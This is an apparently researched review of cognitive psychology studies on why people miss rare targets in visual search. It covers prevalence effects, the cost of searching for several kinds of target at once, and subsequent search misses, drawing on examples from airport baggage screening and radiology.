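Some of the hits in experiments with common targets may be lucky guesses, which would make the low-prevalence effect look larger than it is. In *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search*, Schwark, MacDonald and colleagues (2013) let people either click on the target or, if they hadn't seen it, press a button to report that there was one. People used the button more when targets were common and when the search was hard. But guessing can't explain the difference between two kinds that share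 a "present" key, because a person who has seen nothing is as likely to guess right on a trial with the rare kind as on one with the common kind.

### Expectation and repetition

People don't expect a rare kind of target, and they get less practice at finding it. Most experiments change both at once. Researchers have tried to change expectation alone by showing a symbol before each trial that indicates how likely a target is. Godwin and colleagues report that these cues have had only weak effects. Feedback after each trial has had stronger effects. Godwin and colleagues suspect that people form their own estimate from experience, which a cue can't easily override.

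Their 2015 experiment therefore let people learn the odds from experience. Sixteen people looked for a T among Ls in pairs of displays. In each pair, one display had a 95% chance of containing a T and the other had a 5% chance, always in the same order, so people soon knew what to expect. Overall, half of the displays contained a T.

In one condition, the T was the same colour in both displays. People therefore often practised with the target they seldom saw in the 5% display, so any difference between the displays should have come from expectation. In the other condition, the targets in the two displays were different colours, and practice with the common one helped little with the rare one.

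Rarity had no detectable effect on how quickly people fixated the target in either condition. It did affect whether they recognised it:

| Effect of rarity | Same colour (expectation only) | Different colours (expectation and repetition) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fixate the target | No effect | No effect |
| Change in the log odds of recognising a fixated target | −0.99 | −2.08 |
| Time to respond after fixating the target | No effect | Longer |

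The effect of rarity on recognition roughly doubled when the rare target did not also appear in the other displays. In terms of odds, rarity reduced recognition of a fixated target by a factor of about 2.7 when the colours were the same and about 8 when they differed. Godwin and colleagues suggest that expectation and repetition may contribute about equally to the effect.

The even split is only a rough estimate. On the simpler measure of whether people answered "present", the effect was about three times as large with different colours as with the same colour (−2.25 against −0.70 in log odds), which would give repetition the larger share. Each person also saw only about 16 rare targets, and no condition varied repetition while keeping expectation the same.

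The response times are clearer. Rarity slowed people's responses to a fixated target only when the colours differed, so how quickly people accept a target seems to depend on practice with it. Expectation affected whether they accepted it.

Unlike a screener who looks for all kinds at once, these observers always knew which display was coming. In the 5% displays, "absent" was nearly always right, and people gave that answer faster than in the 95% displays. Habit and early quitting may therefore have contributed to the overall misses. They are less of a problem for the recognition measure, because it counts only targets that people had already looked at.

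### The target held foremost in mind

If people miss bombs because they rarely think of them, keeping a bomb in mind should help, though it may help more with guiding the search than with recognising the bomb. In *The confirmation and prevalence biases in visual search reflect separate underlying processes*, Walenchok, Goldinger and Hout (2020) had people search for letters after a cue that named a colour. The target was usually in that colour for some people but rarely for others, whose best strategy was to look at the other letters first.

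People kept looking at letters in the cued colour even when targets of that colour were extremely rare, but they were better at detecting the common targets, which did not match the cue. Walenchok and colleagues conclude that the most available template guides people's attention, while long experience of how often each target appears determines how easily they recognise it.

Walenchok's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Relationship Between Visual Confirmation Bias and the Low-Prevalence Effect*, gives further evidence that the two are separate. People often missed rare targets whether or not these matched the cue. The thesis also shows that guidance is not completely rigid. When large, spread-out displays made searching a burden, people adopted more deliberate strategies.

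By this reasoning, a screener who has just heard a warning about bombs may look harder at anything that resembles a bomb and still fail to recognise a real one. The experiments can't establish this for baggage because they used coloured letters, whereas a template for baggage has to cover many different objects.

Seeing a picture of the target just before searching may not prevent these misses either. Collins and Schmidt (2026), in *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion*, compared targets that people had memorised earlier with targets whose pictures they saw just before each search. People missed more targets at 10% prevalence than at 90%, and their miss rates did not differ reliably between the two sets of targets. But they raised more false alarms after seeing the pictures, because they were readier to answer "present".

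### When people widen a rare category instead

Some experiments have found the opposite, with people becoming more willing to say they see a thing as it gets rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours that ranged from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some people, until only 6% of dots came from the blue half of the range. Those people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, while people for whom blue dots stayed common did not.

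People broadened their idea of blue when blue dots became rarer, even when researchers told them about the change in advance, told them to be consistent, or offered them money for consistency. This happened whether the change was gradual or sudden. When blue dots became more common instead, people narrowed their idea of blue.

Two further studies used social judgments. In one, as threatening faces became rarer, people began to see threats in faces that they had earlier judged harmless. In the other, people acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed experiments. When unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. This task is closer to an approver's work than any visual search, since people read each proposal and then decided whether to allow it.

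Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. The error-minimising formula predicts the reverse. Albrecht and Spektor (2025) note in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that models built to minimise errors generally favour whichever category has become common. They trained a small neural network on correctly labelled examples, and it then recognised only 61% of items in the rarer category but almost all of those in the common one.

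One explanation of the human result is that people judge each item against others they have seen recently. When nearly all recent dots are purple, a dot in the middle of the range is among the bluest they have seen, so they call it blue. Albrecht and Spektor cite an experiment in which Levari kept the relative position of ambiguous items constant, and the effect shrank or disappeared. They also cite studies in which people widened their idea of what counts as overweight for women but not for men, which a purely automatic process would not explain.

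Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that feedback explained why Levari's results differed from those of the best-known experiments on rare targets. Levari's participants never learned whether they were right, while participants in those experiments learned after every trial. Levari's participants also judged single items rather than searching, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because much older experiments on single items had found that people missed rare signals.

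Lyu and colleagues repeated the dot experiment online and analysed results from 51 people. Each person did it once with feedback after each answer and once without. Half of the first 200 dots were blue, then a tenth of the next 400. Once blue had become rare, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback and more if they didn't. Sensitivity hardly changed in either case. A second experiment used shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded instead of colours and produced a similar pattern.

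Lyu and colleagues attribute the reversal to what people can keep track of. Without feedback, people know only how often they have answered "blue". When they give that answer less often, they may think they have become too strict, and loosen their criterion. With feedback, they can also see their errors. Non-blue dots are now nine times as common as blue ones, so most errors are false alarms, and people become stricter to avoid them.

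A stricter criterion doesn't fully explain the results with feedback. When targets were rare, people sometimes rejected even the bluest dots and the most rounded shapes, which should be unambiguous. Lyu and colleagues think haste may be partly responsible, because people also answered slightly faster when targets were rare.

In the shape experiment, people who first worked with feedback still did not widen the category after the feedback stopped. They seem to have kept the strict criterion they had just learned. If this happens outside the laboratory, someone who trains with feedback on rare targets could take a strict criterion into a job that provides no feedback.

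In visual search, removing feedback usually weakens or removes the low-prevalence effect without fully reversing it. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people look for a T among Ls, with a target on 80% of trials in some blocks and 20% in others. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets when targets were rare. The 98 who received none showed no reliable change in misses, but they raised more false alarms when targets were rare. They seem to have suspected that they were overlooking targets.

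Studies of medical images have found similar results. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), observers had to tell cancerous blood cells from normal ones. According to Caruso and colleagues, both experts and novices became stricter when cancerous cells were rare and they received feedback, but neither group's criterion shifted reliably without it. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) reports a weak widening without feedback when people judged pictures of skin lesions. Lyu and colleagues also cite evidence that fingerprint examiners missed more rare matches or mismatches with feedback, but not without it.

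These experiments all made the whole target category rare, and their results may not carry over to searches where one kind of target is rare and the others are common. According to Lyu and colleagues, people loosen their criterion because they notice themselves answering "yes" less often. In a mixed search with one "present" key, they have no such drop to notice. If razor blades and bombs together appear in half of all bags, a screener rejects about as many bags when bombs are 5% of the total as when they are 25%.

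People who use a separate key for each kind of target could notice that they seldom press one of the keys. Even so, the students who watched for green bars and upright bars, with a key for each, showed no sign of widening the rarer category.

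## What each additional kind of target costs the observer

People who search for several kinds of target do worse than people who search for one, even when all the kinds are equally common. Godwin and colleagues found this loss, called the dual-target cost, with every mixture in their X-ray experiment. The loss is greater when a kind of target is rare.

### The dual-target cost

Early studies suggested that practice could remove the loss from searching for several kinds of target at once. Godwin reports that Neisser, Novick and Lazar found in 1963 that people with long practice could search for ten items as quickly and accurately as for one. But most of those early studies used letters, digits and other simple shapes, so their results may not apply to searches for guns and bombs.

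In the usual modern test, each person searches for one target, then for another, and then for both at once. No display contains more than one target. Menneer and colleagues introduced this comparison in 2004, using targets of two different colours. The combined search was less accurate than the single searches. It also took longer than the two single searches added together, so people would have finished sooner by searching every display twice, once for each colour.

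Adding a second kind of target harms search in different ways, depending on how the two targets differ. In *Costs in searching for two targets* (Menneer, Barrett and colleagues, 2006), people looking for two shapes tilted at different angles effectively searched for only one of them. They did the same with two complex shapes of the same colour. When the tilted shapes also differed in colour, people kept looking for both but searched more slowly. When one target stood out by its colour and the other by its tilt, people were no slower but were less accurate, because all but one participant concentrated on the coloured target. People can therefore neglect one kind of target even when it is not rare.

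Donnelly and colleagues report that searching X-ray images for two kinds of target at once is less accurate if the two kinds differ in colour. Guns and knives both appear blue and can share a template, but orange explosives need a separate one. A screener who already looks for guns should therefore lose less accuracy by adding knives than by adding explosives.

Similarity between kinds of target can matter more than their number. In a 2005 experiment by Smith, Redford and colleagues, which Godwin describes, people learned several families of shapes and then looked for members of any family among other shapes. Even after long training, they did little better than chance. Having fewer families didn't help, but making the families more alike helped a lot.

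### Looking at objects that resemble neither target

A person searching for blue weapons and orange explosives has to look at more objects than a person searching for weapons alone, because the orange objects must be checked too. That would explain some of the extra time. Eye tracking shows that people also waste time on objects of neither colour.

Stroud, Menneer and colleagues (2011), in *Search for multiple targets of different colours*, used abstract shapes modelled on guns and other threats. When people searched for two targets of different colours, they looked more often at colours unlike either target than when they searched for one. A screener looking for blue and orange objects, for example, might also inspect green ones. In *Using the Dual-Target Cost to Explore the Nature of Search Target Representations*, Stroud, Menneer and colleagues report that the problem gets worse as the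 two target colours become less alike. Donnelly and colleagues add that colour guided people's search even less well when the target could have any of eight colours, which together covered half of all hues.

The same thing happens with X-ray images. In *Search for two categories of target produces fewer fixations to target-color items*, Menneer, Stroud and colleagues (2012) gave untrained people 5,376 trials each. Some searched only for metal weapons, some only for explosives, and some for both. Those who searched for both were slower and less accurate. They looked less often at objects in the target colours and disproportionately often at objects in other colours. The resulting misses were particularly noticeable when objects overlapped, as they do in real luggage. People who searched for both still did worse after all that practice, which suggests the encouraging results with letters and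 digits don't carry over to baggage.

Godwin suggests two ways that looking at irrelevant objects could cause misses. First, the time people spend on green objects leaves less for blue and orange ones before they reach their quitting threshold. Second, people have trouble remembering which objects they have already checked. One model of visual search assumes that they remember only the last three, so people who inspect more objects are more likely to recheck some of them. In both cases, they run out of time before they reach the target.

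It is less clear why a second target spoils guidance so badly, because other experiments have shown that people can keep two templates in mind. Menneer, Phillips and colleagues (2004), in *Search efficiency for multiple targets*, suggested that people looking for two targets need a more general description, which guides the search less well. Menneer, Cave and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between working memory and the dual-target cost in visual search*, tested whether the limits of working memory, which holds information for a few seconds, could be responsible. People searched for a T of one colour while remembering a patch of colour for a separate task. They looked at the wrong colours about as often as if they had been searching for two colours. Remembering a letter, a pattern of dots or a tilted bar interfered less with the search.

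The remembered colour seems to have interfered with guidance more generally. It didn't simply attract people's eyes as if it were a second target, because people rarely confused the two. In a further experiment, where the colour of the T changed on every trial, remembering a patch did less harm than a second target does. But people made many errors there and may not have kept up with both tasks.

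Some of the loss may come from how people choose to search. Donnelly and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could search for two colours at once or one after the other, depending on their instructions. Without such instructions, people often switched between colours but favoured one at any given moment. People also rely less on colour when most objects in the target colours are harmless. This is usually the case in luggage, where blue and orange objects are common, so screeners may need to use colour deliberately even though it seldom leads them to a threat.

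Godwin tested 18 airport screeners, all with at least a year in the job. They missed more metal weapons when searching for metal weapons and explosives together than when searching for metal weapons alone. They missed explosives more often than metal weapons, but no more often in the combined search than when searching for explosives alone. Godwin's explanation is that their training had made them especially cautious about explosives.

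Searching for more kinds of target reduced accuracy whether targets were on 5%, 20% or 50% of the trials, which suggests that this effect and the effect of rarity are largely separate and add up. With so few screeners, the experiment could easily have missed an interaction between them. But the University of Southampton's *Visual search for multiple targets*, a summary of one group's research, also reports that the loss of accuracy occurs however much people practise and however often the targets appear.

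### Searching for many remembered targets

People can search for a hundred targets at once, even though adding a second does this much harm. Psychologists call this task hybrid search, because it combines a search through a display with a search through memory. In *Saved by a Log*, people memorised pictures of between 1 and 100 objects and then looked for any of them in displays of up to 16 objects. Response time grew in proportion to the number of objects on the screen, but only with the logarithm of the number of objects in memory. Results from people who had memorised up to 16 objects accurately predicted the response times of other people who had memorised 100.

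Suppose that the observer picks an object, compares it with everything in memory, and moves on if nothing matches. Response time T is then roughly

T = a + n × (b + c × log₂ m)

where n is the number of objects inspected, m is the number of targets in memory, and a, b and c are constants. Doubling n almost doubles the response time. Doubling m only adds the fixed amount c for each object, so going from 50 remembered targets to 100 costs no more than going from one to two.

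*Saved by a Log* illustrates the difference with someone who checks a crowd of 100 people for any of 1,000 friends. If comparing one face with one friend took 25 milliseconds, it would take more than 40 minutes to establish that no friend was there. If each face instead took about ten steps of 25 milliseconds (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is roughly ten), the whole search would take 25 seconds.

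Nobody is sure how memory achieves this. Boettcher, Drew and Wolfe (2017) suggest, as one possibility among several, that it works like the game in which a child guesses a number by asking whether it is bigger than 50, then whether it is bigger than 25, and so on. If every step rules out a fixed fraction of the remembered targets, the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of targets.

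Hybrid search and the dual-target cost probably involve different stages of search. The logarithm describes how long people take to compare an object with what they remember. The dual-target cost arises earlier, when people decide which objects to look at. Donnelly and colleagues think people searching for 100 remembered pictures probably can't guide their eyes as they could for a single colour. They may inspect one object after another. Wei, Zhou and Geng (2024) found, in *A common feature improves guidance efficiency during hybrid search*, that guidance improves when the remembered targets share a feature. This fits the finding that people can search for blue guns and blue knives together.

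The formula predicts search time, so it bears on misses only indirectly. Drew, Boettcher and Wolfe (2017) note that having more possible targets raises error rates slightly, but the formula doesn't predict by how much or which targets people will miss. It suggests that lengthening an already long list should do little harm as long as people take the extra time. If they have only six seconds per bag, they may miss more of whichever kinds take longest to find. The original experiment also used exact pictures that people had studied beforehand, whereas a prohibited items list mostly names broad categories such as "explosives".

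People can also search for categories. Response times follow the same pattern, but the search is slower, and nobody can easily memorise a hundred categories. Even so, people missed fewer than 10% of targets whether they were looking for any of eight exact pictures or for anything in eight categories. They miss more when one search includes both exact pictures and categories.

### Specific objects and broad categories

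A radiologist checking a chest X-ray for pneumonia may correctly find none but miss clear signs of lung cancer. Radiologists call such signs an incidental finding, which is something that may matter to the patient but was not the main reason for the scan. One review found at least one incidental finding in 24% of a mixed collection of cases, though many such findings turn out to be harmless.

Incidental findings are hard to study in a clinic, so *How did I miss that?* (Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill, 2017) describes a laboratory version. Observers memorised three specific objects, such as one particular rabbit, truck and spoon, and three broad categories, such as masks, furniture and plants. The specific objects stood for the suspected illness and the categories for everything else a radiologist should report. Observers had to score perfectly on a memory test before they could start, so they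 knew exactly what to look for. This differs from a well-known experiment in which 20 of 24 radiologists, who had no reason to look for a gorilla, failed to report a picture of one in a lung scan.

Twelve people searched displays of 4, 8 or 16 photographs. Half of the displays contained a target. The specific objects and the broad categories appeared equally often. People missed 9% of the specific objects and 27% of the objects from the broad categories.

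Twelve more people took part in a second experiment, in which the researchers varied the mixture but still put a target in half of the displays:

| Share of trials with a specific object | Share of trials with an object from a broad category | Specific objects missed | Objects from broad categories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 5% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 9% | 23% |
| 10% | 40% | 17% | 14% |

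People missed both kinds of target more often when they were rare. When the broad categories were rare, people missed them more than seven times as often as the specific objects. When the specific objects were rare instead, the two miss rates, 17% and 14%, did not differ reliably.

Wolfe and colleagues had expected people to miss the broad categories by stopping the search too soon. Specific objects are quick to find, so people who learn from them how long a search usually takes may give up before they find a mask or a plant. Early quitting can explain why people miss one kind of target more than another if that kind takes longer to find, as the broad categories did here. This is an exception to the previous section's argument that early quitting can't easily explain such a difference. When no target was present, people in the mixed search gave up slightly sooner than people looking only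 for broad categories.

Practice probably contributed as well. A specific object was always the same picture, while an object from a broad category could be any of 50 pictures. So when both sorts of target were equally common, each specific picture appeared about 50 times as often as any one category picture. People had seen the rabbit many times but may never have seen that particular mask. Screeners face the same problem, because a bomb can take many forms and a screener may know only a few.

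In a third experiment, a display could contain two targets, and people clicked on every target they found. On trials with a single target, they missed 3.6% of specific objects and 36.6% of objects from broad categories. Finding a specific object did not make them less likely to find an object from a broad category in the same display. They found both 61.6% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected if finding one had no effect on finding the other. These misses are therefore different from the subsequent search misses described earlier.

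When a display contained two objects from broad categories, people found both 57% of the time, more than the 42% predicted from the detection rate for single objects. Finding one object seemed to remind them to look for others. If so, an external reminder might also help.

Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020) tried that in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*. Targets from broad categories were again the rarer kind, appearing on 10% of trials. In one block, every tenth trial had a red box around a single object, usually from a broad category, and people only had to say whether that object was a target. On the ordinary trials in between, they missed as many targets from the broad categories as before. Misses didn't fall in a simpler version either, where people searched for one specific object and one category.

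On the trials with a red box, people missed only 2% of the targets and never mistook a harmless object for one, so they knew which objects belonged to their categories. Their difficulty was finding those objects among others or giving them enough attention. Without eye tracking, it is impossible to tell whether people never looked at the objects they missed or looked too briefly to recognise them.

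Nartker and colleagues then had people answer twice on every trial, once for the specific objects and once for the broad categories, in the hope that they would search twice. This didn't clearly help either. Misses fell markedly only when people had to go through a checklist and confirm whether each target was there. This took much longer, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time spent on each display.

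We don't yet know how closely these experiments resemble radiology. The observers were not radiologists, and a particular picture of a rabbit is a much more exact target than a suspected pneumonia. Wolfe and colleagues propose a test that needs only existing records. If their experiment is a good model, radiologists should report incidental findings about as often in patients who have the suspected illness as in patients who don't. Some evidence against the model comes from Rubtsova's *Incidental Findings in Relation to Subsequent Search Misses in Visual Search*, which found subsequent search misses in a simulated rubbish-collecting task but not the errors that Wolfe and colleagues had reported. Rubtsova suggests that the outcome may depend on how difficult the task is, especially on how closely the targets resemble the other objects.

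### Typical and untypical prohibited items

A broad category such as "prohibited items" has typical and untypical members. O'Donnell and Wyble (2022), in *The influence of category representativeness on the low prevalence effect*, gave 44 students 45 seconds to list items banned from hand luggage on planes. Guns were on 25 of the lists, knives on 23, water bottles on 12, fireworks on 2 and gas cans on none.

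New groups of students then searched for prohibited items online. Each display had four separate pictures, and they had two seconds to press the arrow key for the target's position or the space bar if there was no target. Half of the 400 trials included a target. For some students, 180 of those targets were knives and 20 were gas cans, and for others it was the reverse. A second experiment used water bottles and fireworks in the same proportions. The students missed these shares of each kind:

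| Target | Missed when common (45% of trials) | Missed when rare (5% of trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Knives (typical) | 5% | 16% |
| Gas cans (untypical) | 12% | 55% |
| Water bottles (typical) | 9% | 29% |
| Fireworks (untypical) | 8% | 40% |

Rarity reduced detection more for the untypical item in both pairs. The difference between knives and gas cans may be partly due to visibility. Students missed more gas cans even when these were common, and the criterion formula in the previous section predicts that rarity reduces detection more for targets that are hard to see. Students may also have been unfamiliar with gas cans, or have found knives more alarming. The second pair, water bottles and fireworks, largely avoids these problems. Another group of students had rated the two as similar in emotional tone, and people found both equally well when they were common but missed more fireworks when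 they were rare.

The typical items already had low miss rates, which can make any increase look small. Comparing the odds of a miss corrects for this. Based on the average rates, rarity multiplied those odds by about 3.5 for knives and 4 for water bottles, but by about 9 for gas cans and 8 for fireworks.

O'Donnell and Wyble explain the results with a model in which the observer gives each kind of target a priority, which starts higher for typical kinds. Finding a target raises the priority of its kind, while kinds that go unfound slowly lose priority. Finding any prohibited item also gives a small boost to the whole category, with the largest share going to typical members. Finding a gas can therefore raises the priority of knives much more than finding a knife raises the priority of gas cans.

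The results fit this model, although the experiments didn't test it against others. A stricter criterion for untypical items could produce the same pattern, especially since people saw only four pictures at a time and had little searching to do. Typicality only partly offsets the effect of rarity. People found common gas cans more often than rare knives, and common fireworks much more often than rare water bottles.

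The measure of typicality came from students, who probably think of prohibited items differently from people who look for them every day. O'Donnell and Wyble suggest that enough training could make an item more typical for the person searching. They cite research in which screeners who had trained longer were better at detecting improvised bombs. But they warn that what screeners learn from a small set of training images may not help them with new ones.

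## Very rare items, and rare items that appear beside common ones

The rare kinds of target described so far mostly appeared on 5% or 10% of trials. Many dangerous items are much rarer. Such rare targets are hard to study in a laboratory, because a person would have to search 20,000 displays to encounter a one-in-a-thousand target twenty times. Most laboratory displays also contain at most one target, whereas a real bag can hold both a bomb and a water bottle.

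### Seventy-eight prohibited items

In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs overcame the shortage of trials by using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game whose players look for prohibited items in pictures resembling X-rays of hand luggage. The game has millions of users. Mitroff, Biggs and colleagues (2015) argue that its data can answer questions that are intractable in a laboratory (*What can 1 billion trials tell us about visual search?*).

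Mitroff and Biggs examined games played between December 2012 and March 2013, according to Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013). Players had to watch for 78 items, including guns, dynamite, scissors and oversized bottles, and half of the bags contained a prohibited item. Thirty of the items were extremely rare, each appearing less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

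Accounts of the study differ on how much data it used. Medical Xpress gives 20 million searches, while the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives about 200 million. Even in 20 million searches, an item with a frequency of 0.1% would appear about 20,000 times. By comparison, each student in Godwin and colleagues' X-ray experiment had 24 chances to miss the rare kind. Mitroff also told the Association for Psychological Science that the team had repeated the result several times.

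The rarest items had little effect on players' overall results. If no bag held more than one prohibited item, the thirty items appeared in under 4.5% of bags and made up less than 9% of all targets. Missing 73% of those targets therefore added less than seven percentage points to the overall miss rate. A player could do well at the game while usually missing these items, which were more than a third of the list.

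### A fixed loss for each tenfold fall in frequency

Mitroff and Biggs found that detection followed the logarithm of an item's frequency:

detection rate = a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

Here a and b are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Each time an item becomes ten times rarer, its detection rate falls by b percentage points. The rate therefore falls by the same amount when an item goes from appearing in 2% of bags to 0.2% as when it goes from 1% to 0.1%.

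Halving the frequency lowers the detection rate by about 0.3 × b, whatever the starting frequency. A fall from 2% to 1% means ten fewer appearances per thousand bags, and a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% means only one fewer, yet both lower the detection rate equally. So among very rare items, small absolute differences in frequency go with large differences in detection.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of b. The detection rates of the common and the extremely rare items differ by 65 percentage points. If the typical frequencies of the two groups are between one and two tenfold steps apart, which seems likely, each tenfold drop in frequency lowers the detection rate by between 33 and 65 points. A line that steep can't continue for long in either direction, because detection rates can't go above 100% or below 0%. It describes the range of frequencies in the game and is a poor guide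 to much rarer items.

The fit had an adjusted R² of 0.92, so the line accounts for about 92% of the variation in detection rates. That leaves little room for causes unrelated to frequency. However, some of that 92% could be due to a cause that is correlated with frequency. For example, the line would fit just as well if the rarest items were also the hardest to see.

### Other reasons why players miss the rarest items

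Mitroff's explanation is that players adjust to how often each item appears and give the rarest ones a low priority. He rules out a general lack of vigilance because half of the bags contained something to find. Other researchers ruled it out in the laboratory in the same way, by holding the overall prevalence at 50%.

The criterion formula from the section on recognition gives a rough estimate of how large the effect of rarity should be. Suppose a player finds 92% of an item that appears in 2% of bags, and sets the criterion for every item to minimize errors. This requires a d' of about 4.3. If the player could see a rarer item equally well, the formula predicts a detection rate of 76% at a frequency of 0.1%, and 71% at 0.05%. These predictions barely change if the player is assumed to judge ten separate objects in each bag.

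The real players found only 27% of such items. Either they became much stricter about rare items than they needed to be to keep errors down, or they were worse at recognising them. Poor recognition may have come from neglect, but the rare items may also have been harder to see or less familiar to the players.

Biggs, Adamo and Mitroff (2014), in *Rare, but obviously there*, used the game to compare the effects of an item's frequency and its salience, which is how much it stands out from its surroundings. Both predicted how often players found an item, but frequency explained more of the variation. Among the items with frequencies below 0.15%, players missed the less salient ones more often.

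Familiarity is much harder to separate from frequency, because people get to know an item by coming across it. After 1,000 bags, a player has seen an item that appears in 2% of bags about twenty times, and one that appears in 0.1% about once. The player has a 37% chance of never having seen the rarer item. Measuring how conspicuous the items are doesn't help here, because a player can fail to recognise even a very conspicuous object as prohibited.

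Laboratory results suggest that people who know their targets still miss the rare ones. In the experiment by Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill, observers first had to pass a memory test on everything they were looking for. As target frequency fell from 40% to 10%, their miss rates rose at a rate equivalent to 20 percentage points per tenfold fall for specific objects and 39 for broad categories. The figure for categories is within the range estimated for the game. The match may be a coincidence, because the frequencies were far higher than in the game and there were few observers, but the experiment shows that such a steep loss can occur even when people know their targets.

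Players also differ from screeners. A player who overlooks a stick of dynamite loses nothing outside the game, and many people probably play in a hurry. Screeners have training and a strong reason to be careful. But most real bags contain no threat, so screeners also face a low overall prevalence, which the players did not.

Trained people are also worse at spotting targets when they are rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which newly trained screeners checked five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. They spotted more of these weapons in the one set where weapons were common. The game's 73% miss rate for very rare items can't be used to estimate how often airport screeners miss very rare threats, because their training, images and incentives are different.

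The same caution applies to medicine. The distortions of breast tissue mentioned earlier are rare enough to belong with the thirty rarest items in the game. But radiologists learn what these distortions look like before they start work, rather than relying on chance encounters as players do.

### Missing a second target after finding the first

When a bag or a medical scan holds both a rare target and a common one, finding the common one can make people miss the rare one, an error called a subsequent search miss. Biggs (2017) points out in *Getting satisfied with "satisfaction of search"* that this problem arises only if people have to keep searching after their first find.

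Radiologists have known about these errors since the 1960s. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, cite an estimate that these misses make up as much as a third of some types of error in reading X-rays. The usual test in radiology uses pairs of images that are identical except for an extra abnormality in one, typically a simulated lump in the lung. If radiologists are worse at detecting the original abnormality when the extra one is present, the extra one must be the cause.

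Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010), in *Generalized "satisfaction of search"*, were the first to show the effect outside radiology. In ten experiments, untrained people looked for Ts among shapes resembling Ls. Some Ts were dark grey and easy to spot, while others were light grey, like most of the Ls, and hard to spot. A display could contain one T or two, and people clicked on each one they found. They missed a light T more often when they had also found a dark T in the same display than when the light T was alone.

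Whether this happened depended partly on how often each type of T appeared. People were prone to the error when they had reason to think a particular target unlikely and were under pressure to work efficiently. Time limits and rewards could both create this pressure. The number of targets people expected in a display also mattered. Fleck and colleagues suggest that a screener who finds a water bottle, which is easy to spot, may be more likely to miss a box cutter in the same bag.

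A rare threat beside a common prohibited item seems to meet all of these conditions. The screener expects the common item but not the threat, and a queue of passengers is waiting. This is an inference from experiments with letters on a screen. Adamo and colleagues note that people miss more second targets when targets of all kinds are rare, but they consider it unclear whether the rarity of one kind has the same effect.

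Not every experiment produces these misses, as the search for specific objects and broad categories showed.

People often fail to find both targets even when they have nothing else to do. In *Great expectations*, two groups given slightly different instructions found both targets in only 56% and 53% of the displays that contained two, a difference that was not reliable. The groups still differed in the size of the subsequent search miss effect, because researchers measure that effect against how well people find a target on its own.

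### Stopping early

Two findings count against the original explanation, which was that radiologists stopped looking once they had found an abnormality, because they felt satisfied. If that were so, they should finish sooner with images that contain two abnormalities, because they would find one sooner. But Adamo and colleagues report that radiologists in a 1991 study spent as long on these images as on images with a single abnormality. Eye tracking has also shown that people looking for letters usually keep inspecting the display after their first find.

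A 1995 study found that radiologists spent less time on images with several abnormalities. But they had at most 30 seconds for each image and ran out of time on more than 80% of trials, so the result is hard to interpret.

Differences between people provide better support. Those who search for less time after their first find are more likely to miss the second target, even after researchers allow for how well each person sustains attention. People also search for longer if they expect another target. Few people stop immediately, then, but some may stop too soon. The correlation could also arise simply because searching for longer gives anyone more chance of finding whatever is left.

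### Looking for more of the same

Finding one target may instead prepare people to find others like it. Biggs and colleagues tested this in 2015 with nearly 100 kinds of target from Airport Scanner. Players were less likely to miss the second item if it had the same colour as the first or belonged to the same category, such as a gun and bullets. They did best when the two items were identical, but even then they missed the second one more often than they should have, so a lack of similarity can't fully explain the misses.

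This could be a particular problem for rare kinds. A screener's first find will usually be something common, and if it prepares the screener to find more of the same, a rare item that looks different will be harder to find. For example, finding a razor blade, which looks blue on the X-ray, would not prepare the screener well to find an explosive, which looks orange.

### Attention taken up by the first find

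People may also miss the second target because remembering what the first one was and where it was leaves less attention and working memory for the rest of the search. In a 2013 experiment by Cain and Mitroff, people missed fewer second targets if the first one disappeared from the display as soon as they found it.

In a later experiment, the search ended when people found the first target, and the same display returned a few trials later with that target removed. People then detected the remaining target as often as one that had been the only target from the start. According to Biggs, airport screeners also miss fewer second targets when they see a display again in this way than when they continue searching.

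Adamo, Cain and Mitroff (2013), in *Self-Induced Attentional Blink*, compared these misses with the attentional blink, in which people watching a rapid stream of items tend to miss a target that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after another one. People searching a display were similarly prone to miss a second target if their eyes reached it within that interval after landing on the first. This explains only some of the misses, because people often reach the second target much later.

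Adamo and colleagues cite another experiment in which clutter around a target did no harm when it was the only target, but made people more likely to miss it after they had found another. Dealing with clutter and dealing with a target already found seem to draw on the same limited attention. That limit may also explain why time pressure does so much harm. In *Influence of Time Pressure on Successive Visual Searches*, 24 people did two searches in a row. As time pressure increased, their accuracy fell slightly in the first search and steeply in the second. Because the searches were separate, the result shows how people use limited time, not how finding one target makes them miss another.

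None of these explanations covers all the evidence. Adamo and colleagues combine them by proposing that the first target a person finds becomes the target template. This would make similar targets easier to find but take up working memory, and the effect would fade as the person kept searching. The theory was largely untested when they published it.

The step at which people fail is also uncertain. In searches for letters, people never looked at about half of the second targets they missed, but radiologists reading chest X-rays had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Adamo and colleagues suggest that radiologists know where abnormalities tend to appear, whereas letters appear in random places. An abnormality is also harder to tell from its surroundings than a T is from an L.

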